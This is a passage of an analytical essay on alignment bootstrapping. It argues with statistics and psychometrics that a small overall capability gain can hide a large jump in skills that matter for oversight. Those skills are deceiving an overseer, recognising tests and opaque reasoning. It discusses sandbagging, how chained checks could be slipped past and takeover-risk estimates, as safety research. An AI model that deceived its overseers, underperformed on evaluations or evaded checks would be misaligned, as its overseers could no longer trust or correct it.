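# Is AI capability one-dimensional? Whether a small overall gain can hide a large jump in one skill

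## Alignment plans in which each AI helps align a slightly more capable one

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Part of that work is oversight, which means checking what the system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Oversight gets harder as systems approach and pass human ability, because people cannot reliably check work they do not understand. One popular proposal, called alignment bootstrapping, is to work in stages. People align a first system that they can still understand, that system helps them align a slightly more capable one, and each new system helps align its successor, until the systems are far beyond anything a person could have checked directly. The phrase "slightly more capable" treats capability as one quantity, but the plan's safety depends on a few particular skills, which may not improve at the same rate as the rest.

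Suppose a company trusts model N and wants it to oversee its successor, model N+1. On twenty tests, each scored out of 100, N averages 60 and N+1 averages 62. The models tie on nineteen of them. The other test measures how well a model can mislead someone who is checking its work, and N scores 50 on it while N+1 scores 90. That 40-point gain raises the average by only two points. But N's job is to notice when N+1 is misleading it, so the two-point difference greatly understates the gap that matters for oversight.

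The numbers are invented, and real releases are unlikely to be so lopsided, but the arithmetic of averages doesn't rule out such a case. Whether anything else does depends on how abilities are correlated in actual AI systems.

### Benchmarks, correlation and the general factor

Developers mostly measure AI with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks or questions that they give to many models to compare their scores. Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing*, an interview with researchers at the AI company Anthropic, mentions the familiar problem that the best models eventually score so high on a benchmark that it has little room left to measure stronger ones.

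A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1, you can predict either score perfectly from the other, while at 0, a high score on one test gives no reason to expect a high or low score on the other. People's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, so someone above average at arithmetic is probably above average at vocabulary too. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. It lets them summarise much of the shared variation with a single statistical variable, the general factor, or g. A test's loading is how strongly it depends on that factor, and the residual is the part of a score that the factor does not predict.

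Researchers have built similar summaries for AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. The overall step between two models is the difference between their scores on such a measure. A skill jump is a gain in one skill much larger than the overall step would predict, like the forty points in the invented case. Skill jumps matter most in the oversight-relevant skills, which affect whether an overseer can judge an AI correctly. These skills are deceiving, detecting deception, and recognising that a situation is a test.

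### The argument in four premises

Alignment bootstrapping resembles a proof by induction, which shows that a claim is true in a first case and that, if it is true in one case, it is true in the next.

1. **A trustworthy start.** People can build a first system that they have good reason to trust.
2. **Small steps.** Each new system is only slightly more capable than the system that oversees it.
3. **A competent overseer.** At every step the overseer can tell whether its successor is safe, and can help to fix it if it is not.
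4. **No accumulation.** Small errors at one step do not carry over and grow at the next.

If all four hold, the last system in the chain is aligned, however capable it is, and no human had to check it.

People disagree about every one of these, though optimists and pessimists partly agree about the trustworthy start. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, grants that most current language models are pretty well aligned but explains why he expects the hard part to come later. Current models still do work that a person can read and judge. When people can no longer do that, a developer has no ground truth to train against and has to rely on the model behaving well for the right reasons in situations nobody can check.

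Small risks to alignment can accumulate over many steps. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it survives 34 steps is about one half. Defenders answer that the steps are not independent, because each overseer looks for whatever went wrong and repairs it. They compare alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a slight nudge and goes over the rim only after a hard one. Their reply therefore assumes that each step disturbs alignment only slightly.

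### From iterated amplification to the plans of 2026

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, developed an early version of this idea, called iterated amplification, in the second half of the 2010s. A person faces a question too hard to answer alone, breaks it into parts and gives the parts to several copies of the current model. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together are a stronger system than the model by itself. Developers then train a new model to give the group's answers directly, and the cycle repeats with the new model. The overseer's advantage at each turn comes from extra labour, since a whole team oversees the training of a single model.

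OpenAI made a version of this plan its official aim in 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use it, along with large amounts of computing power, to align much stronger systems. Google DeepMind's published safety plans include a version called amplified oversight, and Anthropic's include one called scalable oversight.

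Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the most explicit treatment of such plans in 2025. He argued that human researchers should aim to make themselves safely replaceable and leave the alignment of superintelligence to the systems that replace them. In one variant, a first AI system builds and vouches for a more capable second one, which does the same for a third. For the first hand-over, he required the AI agents to be more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable than them on *all* the dimensions relevant to the task. In his example of the later steps, copies of a simulated researcher that can do three months of good work check a version that can do six months, which then checks a version that can do twelve.

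In that proposal, Clymer asks for superiority skill by skill when people hand over to machines, but the illustration of machines handing over to other machines expresses the step as a single number, months of work. One critic caricatured the scheme as people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government run by geniuses. The caricature makes a fair point about trust, but it also ranks everyone on a single scale.

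The same thing happened, at greater length, in the discussion that followed Hubinger's post in late 2025. A more optimistic researcher made the inductive argument in nearly its pure form. He said that an aligned AI N can help align AI N+1, and that the first case already exists because some current models are both fairly smart and well aligned. He added that AI N+1 is *less* capable than AI N for most of its training, so AI N can help set its successor's values while AI N is still the more capable of the two.

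Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance. His chief worry was that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between successive models keeps widening. A respondent who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index asked what units he had in mind. Scores on the index rise roughly in a straight line over time. So do the top scores on LMArena, a site that computes Elo ratings from people's comparisons of two models' answers. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts which model will win a comparison, and 400 points correspond to odds of about ten to one. The exponential curve comes from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half of the time. The logarithm of that length also rises in a straight line. Hubinger replied that revenue from AI also grows exponentially and may indicate how fast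 the set of feasible tasks is growing, though he conceded that translating this into the difficulty of oversight is tricky.

This disagreement is almost entirely about the size of the overall step. There was hardly any discussion of whether a step of a given size might bring much larger gains in some skills than in others. Hubinger reported from experience that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems, which suggests that nobody had yet relied much on AIs to align their successors.

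Since then, the laboratories' statements have been hopeful and fairly specific about what is missing. Leike, by now at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment is not solved* after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. He argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, and that they do not have to align superintelligence directly. He expects to get there through incremental improvements, in "a transition that looks pretty continuous", which would let the safeguards develop along with the models. He also reports little progress, after much of a year's research, on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, whose results are difficult to score.

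Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) takes Clymer's line of thought further. It considers letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. It recommends doing so only slightly above the minimum level of capability the job requires. That advice is harder to follow if capability is uneven, because the job needs several skills. The AI isn't ready until the weakest of them is good enough, and by then some other skill, perhaps one that nobody wanted, may be well past the minimum.

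By mid-2026, AI systems were doing much of the practical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code as of May, but that present systems could not yet design their own successors unaided. In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described automated alignment researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent takes a single alignment failure, searches the literature and proposes a remedy. The paper reported that the agents found fixes for all ten failures they worked on without degrading the models' capabilities. On deception, they closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

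That is encouraging for the plan, though Anthropic acknowledges limits. The company chose failures that an objective benchmark can score. It repeats a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that when work is hard to supervise, the only check on an automated researcher is fallible human judgement, and the researcher's mistakes can go unnoticed. Also, showing that a remedy carries over from small models to larger ones does not show that a weaker overseer can judge a stronger successor.

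### The premise that needs a single scale

Advocates rarely defend the competent-overseer premise on its own. They infer it from the small-steps premise, reasoning that the overseer can still judge its successor because the successor is only a little more capable. This inference assumes that capability is one-dimensional.

A little notation makes the gap visible. Let C be a model's overall capability, D its skill at deceiving an overseer and M its skill at detecting deception. Put D and M on one scale like the Elo scale, where the difference between them predicts whether the deceiver or the detector wins. Safety at a given step depends on

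D(N+1) − M(N),

the successor's deceiving set against the *overseer's* detecting. The small-steps premise is about something else, C(N+1) − C(N).

If capability were strictly one-dimensional, overall capability would fix both skills. There would be some function f with D = f(C) and some function g with M = g(C), and the difference that matters would split into two parts:

[f(C(N)) − g(C(N))] + [f(C(N+1)) − f(C(N))].

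The left-hand bracket compares model N's ability to deceive with its ability to detect deception. Developers have time to study this because they already have model N. The right-hand bracket is the growth in the ability to deceive over one step in overall capability. If the curve f has no steep stretches, a small overall step keeps that growth small, and the inference holds.

If skills vary somewhat independently, then D = f(C) + r, where r is the residual, the part of the deceiving skill that overall capability does not predict. The successor has its own residual, and we cannot infer its size from the successor's overall score. In the invented case at the beginning, the residual would account for nearly all of the forty points. The probability of a large residual depends on the loadings, the number of skills that matter and the number of steps in the chain.

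The plan requires the gap between the overseer and the AI it helps align to be small in every skill relevant to oversight, but a small overall step only guarantees that the gap is small on average. The premise that errors don't accumulate from one step to the next has the same weakness, because an overseer cannot correct an error it misses.

Strict one-dimensionality would not be enough for these plans either, because each skill would also have to rise gently with overall capability. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* offers rough guesses that suggest how steep such a curve might be, though they concern risk rather than skill. If developers do nothing in particular about the danger, it estimates the risk as equivalent to a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover for AIs that triple the pace of AI research and development, about 5% for AIs that multiply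 the pace by ten, and 25% for AIs just able to automate the work entirely. These are one writer's estimates, described in the post as very uncertain, and part of the rise comes from people handing more capable systems more power.

Redwood's post also discusses opaque reasoning, a skill that may not improve in step with the others. Opaque reasoning is thinking that a model does without writing it out in the chain of thought, the text in which many current models work through a problem. The post treats it as a main driver of undetected misalignment and expects it to grow with general capability, but adds that its relation to written-out reasoning "isn't entirely obvious" for future systems. A change of architecture that let models reason at length without text might sharply increase opaque reasoning while barely changing most benchmark scores.

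Hubinger describes another way a sudden change could arise. In his account, a language model can play many characters, and training selects the ones that perform well. A weak model does best playing an AI character from fiction, whose misbehaviour tends to be theatrical and easy to spot, such as blackmail. A strong enough model may do better by acting as it guesses a real superintelligence would, and a misaligned character of that kind could be much better at concealment. If training replaces the first character with the second, skill at hiding could jump while general ability rises only slightly. This is still conjecture. Hubinger says the misaligned characters seen so far are poor at hiding, though he also sees signs that models are getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated.

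### The objection from psychometrics

The general factor of intelligence, or g, comes from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement. The closest thing to a psychometric critique of alignment plans that assume such a factor is *There is no IQ for AI* (2023). The post explains what g means in people and why psychologists take it seriously, then denies that AI has any equivalent. Its main evidence is the order in which AI gained abilities. People once saw chess and logic as the highest forms of thought, then art and language, and machines mastered them all while still failing at things a child can do. For example, models that wrote rhyming poetry could not count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous". According to the post, many safety strategies nevertheless implicitly assume something like an AI IQ, including the plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

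The post deserves credit for criticizing early on, and rightly, arguments that assume a single scale of capability without saying so. Its claim that there is no general factor is less convincing. Commenters pointed out that language models' scores on different tasks should correlate positively, since larger models trained on more data get better at most things together, and that some papers had already reported a general factor stronger than the one in humans. Others distrusted those papers because they counted several fine-tuned versions of the same base model as separate cases, which inflates the correlations. One commenter noted that, whichever side is right, correlations among existing models do not by themselves predict the order in which new abilities will appear.

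A strong general factor would make stepwise oversight easier to trust, but another commenter observed that it would also make early warnings rarer. If dangerous skills rise together, the world is less likely to see one of them before the rest arrive.

The plan can fail even if AI has a strong general factor. The factor could explain most of the variation across tests and still greatly underpredict an AI's ability in one dangerous skill, which could be enough for the plan to fail. Psychometrics also offers a stronger reason for doubt, which the 2023 post doesn't discuss. According to the ability differentiation hypothesis, abilities are less correlated among more able test-takers. If anything similar held for machines, the overall gain from one AI to the next would become a poorer guide to gains in individual skills as the AIs became more capable. Nobody appears to have published this argument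 against bootstrapping.

### What defenders can answer

Defenders of these plans can first point out that overseers gain skills too. Model N is better than its predecessor at detecting lies as well as telling them, and much of what makes a good liar (a grasp of what the other party knows and expects) also helps in detecting lies. If deceiving and detecting draw on the same abilities, an unusual gain in one should bring a gain in the other. But the overseer is always one generation behind. When deception jumps in model N+1, the matching gain in detection is also in N+1, the model that N has to check.

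The overseer can have advantages that its successor lacks, though. Hubinger emphasizes interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He writes that a more capable model can be better at acting aligned in a test, but is not clearly better at not thinking about the deception. If that is right, a jump in outward deception would not necessarily let the successor fool an overseer that reads its internal states.

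Unevenness can also help the overseer. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts work with a model that knows more about a subject than they do but that they cannot simply trust, and researchers compare the results with expert answers. Optimists in the late-2025 exchange cited the success of these experiments as evidence that the inductive step works. Critics replied that the experiments succeeded because people and models were good at different things. In one transcript, the model answered a question about a long story, and the participant asked for the supporting passage, which turned out to support a different answer. Only the model had read the whole story, but the participant understood that passage better. Such differences help a weaker overseer only while it is still better at something, so the experiments are weak evidence about overseeing a successor that is better at everything.

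One defence of these plans, which goes back to Christiano, is that as AI systems do more work, they produce more that needs checking but also supply more workers to check it. A hundred copies of model N can spend a week checking what model N+1 produced in an hour. No system ever has to judge a vastly smarter one alone, and the large shift from human-level to superhuman systems becomes many small shifts, each with a proportionate effort behind it. This seems right for errors that any careful reader would find given time. It is less convincing for a jump in one skill, because a hundred copies of one model share its blind spots. A reader commenting under *Alignment is not solved* argues, about automated research in general, that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that closely related models do not provide that independence.

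Several objections to bootstrapping would apply even if all skills improved evenly at each step. Some critics doubt that companies in a race will devote enough of their AI labour to alignment, since they do not devote most of their human labour to it now. Others compare the task to computer security, where patching old holes has never stopped new ones from appearing. A further worry is that some model in the chain will be able to build its successor but not align it, because progress in capability is easier to verify than progress in alignment.

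The most practical way to handle uneven steps is to test important skills like deception separately instead of relying on a single overall score. In 2023, a commenter on *There is no IQ for AI* proposed separate benchmarks for skills including coding, persuasion and manipulation, and getting past safety measures, and asked what would go wrong with this approach. Redwood Research describes similar "trustedness evaluations", which check particular properties of a model, such as opaque reasoning, to judge whether serious hidden misalignment is plausible. A developer who ran such tests before each hand-over could find the forty-point jump in the invented example and halt the process.

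The weak point is that a model may do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The same commenter listed undetected sandbagging among the things that could spoil the scheme, but thought it could either be overcome or was unlikely. Recognising a test is one of the oversight-relevant skills, and a jump in that skill alone would make measurements of all the others less trustworthy.

Leike reports that Anthropic found one dataset was causing much of Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, and removed it. The resulting model was a lot less aware of tests and also a lot less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness accounts for little of the improvement he sees in Anthropic's models. This is limited evidence that a small overall gain can hide a large jump in one skill, because he does not say how the removal affected the model's general scores. But if one dataset among many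 can change a skill relevant to oversight that much, a developer could also add such a dataset without noticing, and the measured gain in overall capability might barely reflect it.

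## How a small overall gain can contain a large gain in one skill

A new AI model can be slightly better than its predecessor overall and much better at one skill, for at least three reasons. First, general ability only partly determines each skill, so one skill can improve somewhat independently of the others. Second, test scores hardly change over some ranges of ability and rise steeply over others. Third, many tasks are long chains of steps, where a slight improvement at each step multiplies into a large improvement in the chance of finishing. Only the first reason requires capability to have more than one dimension, since the other two can produce a jump even if a single quantity determines every skill.

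### Skills that depend only partly on general ability

The simplest statistical account of the positive manifold splits each skill into a general part and a part of its own:

skill = L × g + √(1 − L²) × u

Here g is a model's general ability, L is the loading and u is the residual. Both g and u have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one across a reference group of AI models. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and in a bell curve about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. The square root keeps the skill's standard deviation at one. If L is 0.9, the skill correlates 0.9 with general ability, which accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the skill's variation.

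Suppose general ability rises by some step from one model to the next. On average the skill rises by L times that step. But the successor also has a residual of its own, because a new mix of training data or a new method can strengthen one skill and neglect another. Let r now stand for the correlation between the old residual and the new one. If r is 1, the successor inherits all its predecessor's peculiar strengths and weaknesses, and if r is 0 it inherits none. The gain in the skill then has a mean of L × (step in g) and a standard deviation of

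√(2(1 − r)(1 − L²)).

The 2 is there because both residuals vary, and the factor 1 − r takes out what they share.

With a loading of 0.9, an r of 0.5 and an overall step of 0.2 standard deviations, the expected gain in the skill is 0.18, and the standard deviation of that gain is about 0.44. A gain of at least one full standard deviation, five times the overall step, happens about 3% of the time, because it is 1.88 of the gain's own standard deviations above the expected gain. If 20 of a model's skills vary independently, the chance that at least one gains that much is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. With a loading of 0.8, the chance is about 8% for a single skill and 81% for at least one of the 20.

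| Loading (L) | Correlation of residuals (r) | A given skill gains at least 1 SD | At least one of 20 skills does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001% | 0.03% |

An overseer only needs to worry about jumps in dangerous skills. A sudden gain in detecting deception, for instance, is welcome in a successor. If deceiving and recognising tests are the only dangerous skills among the 20, the chance that at least one of them jumps is about 6% per step in the original example, compared with 46% for all 20 skills. A chain of ten steps then contains 0.6 dangerous jumps on average, which is still a lot for a plan that has to work at every step.

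The calculation makes a good many assumptions:

- The values of L and r are illustrations, not estimates from real models.
- General ability and the residuals follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Heavier tails would make extreme jumps, of two or three standard deviations, more common.
- Every skill has the same loading, and the loading is the same for weak models as for strong ones.
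- The residuals of different skills are independent. If skills share causes, jumps come in clusters, so fewer steps contain a jump but those that do tend to contain several.
- We know the step in g exactly and the tests contain no measurement error. In practice developers have to estimate the step from test scores, and some apparent jumps are noise.
- Nobody is aiming at a particular skill. A developer who trains hard on one raises its expected gain well above 0.18.
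- A standard deviation means the same amount of skill everywhere on the scale.

Constant loading is the important assumption for the psychometric argument because it rules out ability differentiation, in which abilities become less correlated among stronger models. Jumps happen even under this assumption. Differentiation would make them more likely by lowering the loading, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 would nearly triple the chance of a jump in a given skill.

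Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives a related toy example in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits are normally distributed and independent, even at the extremes. The smartest people are still not the richest, because someone at the top on one trait is rarely also at the top on the other.

In the table, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the chance of a jump in at least one skill from almost even to about one in 4,000. Successive models from one company often share data, code and staff, which is a reason to expect a high r, but a new training method could lower it.

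Taking smaller steps makes a large jump in one skill less likely, but how much less depends on whether r rises as the steps shrink. If r stays at 0.5, there is still about a 20% chance that one of the 20 skills gains a full standard deviation, even when general ability does not rise at all. It is more plausible that models closer together also have more similar residuals. If a developer cuts the step to a quarter of its size and 1 − r also shrinks to a quarter, the chance that a given skill gains a full standard deviation drops below one in 100,000. Gains that are large *relative to the overall step* become more common, with a given skill gaining at least five times the overall step about 17% of the time, but the overseer cares about the absolute gap.

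Smaller steps therefore work well if peculiar strengths build up gradually, but if a strength arrives all at once, a single step will still contain the whole jump. Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of being evaluated might have arrived this way, since much of it came from a single dataset.

### Differences between models and changes within one line

Researchers usually estimate loadings from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, so the loadings describe how models differ from one another. Alignment bootstrapping depends on how skills change from model N to its successor, model N+1, and that pattern may differ.

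*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes how a correlation across a population can reverse within each of its members. For example, people who respond faster on mental tests tend to be more accurate, but any one person becomes less accurate when they speed up. The paper also cites simulations in which each person varies along two, three or four dimensions over time, yet a single factor adequately fits the differences *between* people. By the same reasoning, a single factor could fit the differences between AI models very well even if each company's models improve along more than one dimension.

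Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested this on human abilities in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. Over roughly six months, 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties did nine tasks of perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory on about 100 days. The general factor was much less prominent in each person's day-to-day variation than in the differences between people, and the pattern of correlations varied from person to person.

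Practice also changed what some of the tests measured. At the start, scores on the working memory tasks had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with reasoning scores on an established paper test, depending on how long the items stayed on screen. By the end, the correlations had fallen to between 0.50 and 0.68. Similarly, if a developer trains a model heavily on tasks that resemble a benchmark, the benchmark score could become a poorer guide to the model's other abilities.

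I would not take the analogy far, because daily ups and downs in a person's performance are unlike years of AI progress, in which developers keep adding computing power and data that improve most skills together. Over many releases, the general factor within one company's models could be as strong as the factor between companies. One small release brings less of this shared improvement, so each skill's own variation makes up more of the change.

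A correlation usually weakens when we look only at cases with similar scores, an effect statisticians call range restriction. The heights of fathers and sons are clearly correlated across a whole population, but much less so among fathers whose heights are within a few centimetres of each other. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austria, where medical schools select students solely by an entrance examination. Researchers can compare examination results with later performance only for the applicants who did well enough to get in.

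If the original correlation is L and general ability spreads only k times as widely in the restricted group, the new correlation is

Lk / √(1 − L² + L²k²).

With L at 0.9 and k at one fifth, the correlation is about 0.38. General ability accounts for 81% of the variation in the skill across the full range of models, but only about 15% among models this close together. One more unit of general ability still brings 0.9 more units of the skill on average, but these models differ so little in general ability that their residuals account for most of the variation in the skill.

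The same arithmetic applies to the steps in a company's line of models. If r is 0.5 and the overall steps vary in size with a standard deviation of 0.2, the size of an overall step also has a correlation of 0.38 with the gain in a given skill.

*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt on the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it. The examination looks useless because everyone left in the comparison did well on it. Someone who assumes that a small overall gain rules out a large gain in one skill makes the reverse mistake, expecting a high correlation across the full range of models to hold among models with similar overall scores.

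Range restriction can also lead sceptics to see ability differentiation where there is none. If the best current models are close together in general ability, their scores on different tests can correlate weakly even when each test's loading on the general factor is constant. Any test of differentiation, in people or in machines, has to distinguish it from range restriction.

### Tests that turn small gains into large ones

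Now suppose capability really is one-dimensional, with no residuals at all. A small gain in ability can still produce a large gain in a score, because the curve linking the two usually has the shape of a flattened S. The standard version is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − d)))

The test's difficulty, d, is the ability at which a model gets half the questions right. The steepness of the curve is set by a. At a score of p, the slope is a × p × (1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

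On a test with steepness a = 1, gaining half a unit of ability takes a model that starts just below the middle from about 44% to 56%. The same gain takes a model from 5% to 8%, or from 95% to 97%. A test is steep when its questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one then needs little more ability to answer most of them. On a much steeper test, with a = 4, gaining half a unit across the middle raises the score from 27% to 73%.

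The flat lower end of the curve makes a dangerous skill harder to monitor. While a model scores near zero, its ability can grow over several releases with little change in the score, and then one more gain of the same size can raise the score a lot.

A jump in a score is sometimes only an artifact of the test, but it matters when we care about the probability itself, such as the chance that a deceiver gets past a detector. On the Elo scale, that chance follows an S-shaped curve as the difference between their ratings changes. A 200-point gain raises the deceiver's chance from about 1% to 3% if it starts 800 points behind the detector, but from 50% to 76% if the two start level.

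This is a concern for alignment bootstrapping, which deliberately keeps the overseer and its successor close in capability. Unless the overseer has some large advantage, such as access to the successor's internal workings or many more hours of labour, the contest is near the steepest part of the curve, where a modest gain in skill at deception matters most.

### Chained steps and thresholds

Many tasks require a long run of steps with no fatal mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% would add only four points on a benchmark of single steps, but it would raise the success rate on a 50-step task from about 8% to about 61%.

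*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the longest task a model can complete half of the time. The length is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, rounded up, where p is the model's reliability on each step. The formula gives 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short questions while it is very rapid on long tasks.

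The arithmetic is the same for an AI that has to get past 50 separate checks without being caught. If each check catches it 5% of the time, it gets through all of them about 8% of the time. If each catches it 1% of the time, it gets through about 61% of the time. These figures assume the checks are independent, which real checks may not be. An overseer that becomes suspicious after one odd result and looks harder at the next will catch the AI more often than the formula predicts. If all 50 checks share a blind spot, together they may catch little more than a single check would.

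Tasks that need several skills at once behave similarly. Suppose a task has three parts, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is about 16%. If its success rate on the weakest part rises to 80%, the overall rate rises to about 65%. General improvement may have made the model good at the other two parts long before, with little visible effect until the weakest part jumped. Deception plausibly works like this, since it requires both knowing what the overseer can see and keeping a story consistent.

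The chain formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that no mistake can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues present these assumptions as simplifications. They tested real models on a task that requires almost no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

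Accuracy also fell as the runs went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more new ones, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected. When the task required many steps in one go, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps if it answered directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could do more than 100. Changing how a model is trained can evidently improve this skill greatly.

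Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a continuous version of the formula to METR's results on longer software and research tasks. He found that the results fit fairly well with a model in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The fit also suggests that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that AI agents rarely recover from a mistake.

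Ord dropped the constant failure rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the accumulated risk grows as task length to the power k, and k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord took this to mean that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. He also noted that k had hardly changed as models improved.

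This strengthens the chain argument, because the same improvement on short tasks produces a larger gain in task length. With a constant rate, halving the failure rate on short tasks doubles the length of task a model can complete half of the time. If k stays at 0.6, the same halving multiplies that length by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since proved that such curves cannot show whether risk falls within a task. Some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. If so, the tasks that agents still complete at greater lengths are mostly the less risky ones, and the overall curve flattens even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. The factor of 3.2 still holds because it depends only on the curve across tasks, but its explanation is uncertain again.

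Zhao also ran four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models. In each one, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A step can therefore be harder within a long task than on its own.

That helps to explain a result in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which compares ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If successes were independent, it would succeed on 33.0% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to correlated errors, with agents persisting in a mistake. I don't think that can be the whole explanation. If successes at different steps were positively correlated and each step were as easy as before, the chance of getting them all right would be *higher* than the independent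 prediction, so the steps must have become less reliable. This fits the paper's finding that, for GLM-4.5 Air, the share of attempts that ended before the first subtask was finished rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

So pᵗ is a poor forecast of how a particular model will do on a particular task. A small gain in p can still produce a large gain on long tasks, but the size of that gain has to be measured on tasks of the relevant length.

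### What "small" and "large" mean without a unit

Everything so far assumes that one gain can be larger than another. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* objects that most benchmark scores can't support such comparisons. A typical score is the fraction of tasks a model completes from a mixed collection. This score is enough to rank models roughly, but ten points near the bottom may represent much more or much less progress than ten points near the top, depending on which tasks the designers included.

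The post's main example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point rise might mean that a model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has acquired one missing skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. The score alone doesn't show which happened. Combining many benchmarks may not help much, since they are far from independent. The post's guess is that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be equivalent to about three data points.

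METR's time horizons have a more natural unit, but the size of a gain still depends on how we measure it. In the data Ord used, the horizons were doubling about every seven months. Each seven-month step therefore adds as much as all previous progress combined if we count in minutes, but the same amount as any other step if we count in doublings.

This objection is right about most scores, and it means we can't read the 0.2 in the earlier calculation as a fixed quantity of intelligence. Some jumps disappear when we change the scale. A steep section of a score curve flattens if we stretch that part of the axis, and a hyperbolic rise in task length can come from a slow rise in reliability per step.

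Stretching a scale does not remove imperfect correlation. If one model ranks above another overall but below it in some skill, stretching either scale will not make the two rankings agree. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to be such a case on FrontierMath in December 2025. One solved about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 20% of those in the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%, so their order varied even within mathematics.

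We can also express the worry about bootstrapping in terms of rank. In the one-factor example, a model that starts in the middle of the reference group moves up to the 58th percentile in general ability. If one of its skills also starts in the middle and gains a full standard deviation, that skill moves up to the 84th percentile. Stretching the scales doesn't change these percentiles, but they depend on which models are in the group. A company could therefore change how large a step looks by choosing how many models to release in between.

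A better unit for oversight is how often the overseer catches the successor when it misbehaves. The post is more favorable to measures like this, including Elo ratings, whose units come from the activity itself. A rating earned in one kind of contest may not carry over to another, and an overseer can be good at catching one form of deception and bad at catching another. But a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 60% is large regardless of how general capability has changed.

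Anyone who calls a step "small" in this sense has to measure the catch rate directly, by setting the overseer against the successor.

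## Human intelligence tests: are abilities less correlated among the most able?

In 1927 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared two groups of children on the same 12 mental tests. The correlation between tests averaged 0.47 among 78 children he considered normal and 0.78 among 22 he labelled "defective". *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) credits Spearman with first proposing this pattern, which psychologists call ability differentiation or Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

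If general ability is all the tests share, and every test has the same loading L, any two tests correlate at L². Spearman's figures would then imply loadings of about 0.88 in the low-ability group and 0.68 in the normal group. General ability would account for 78% of the variation in each test among the first group of children, but only 47% among the second. The earlier calculation of skill jumps assumed that strong AI models have the same loadings as weak ones. Psychologists have tested the equivalent assumption in people for almost a century and still disagree about it.

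### Fuel and bottlenecks

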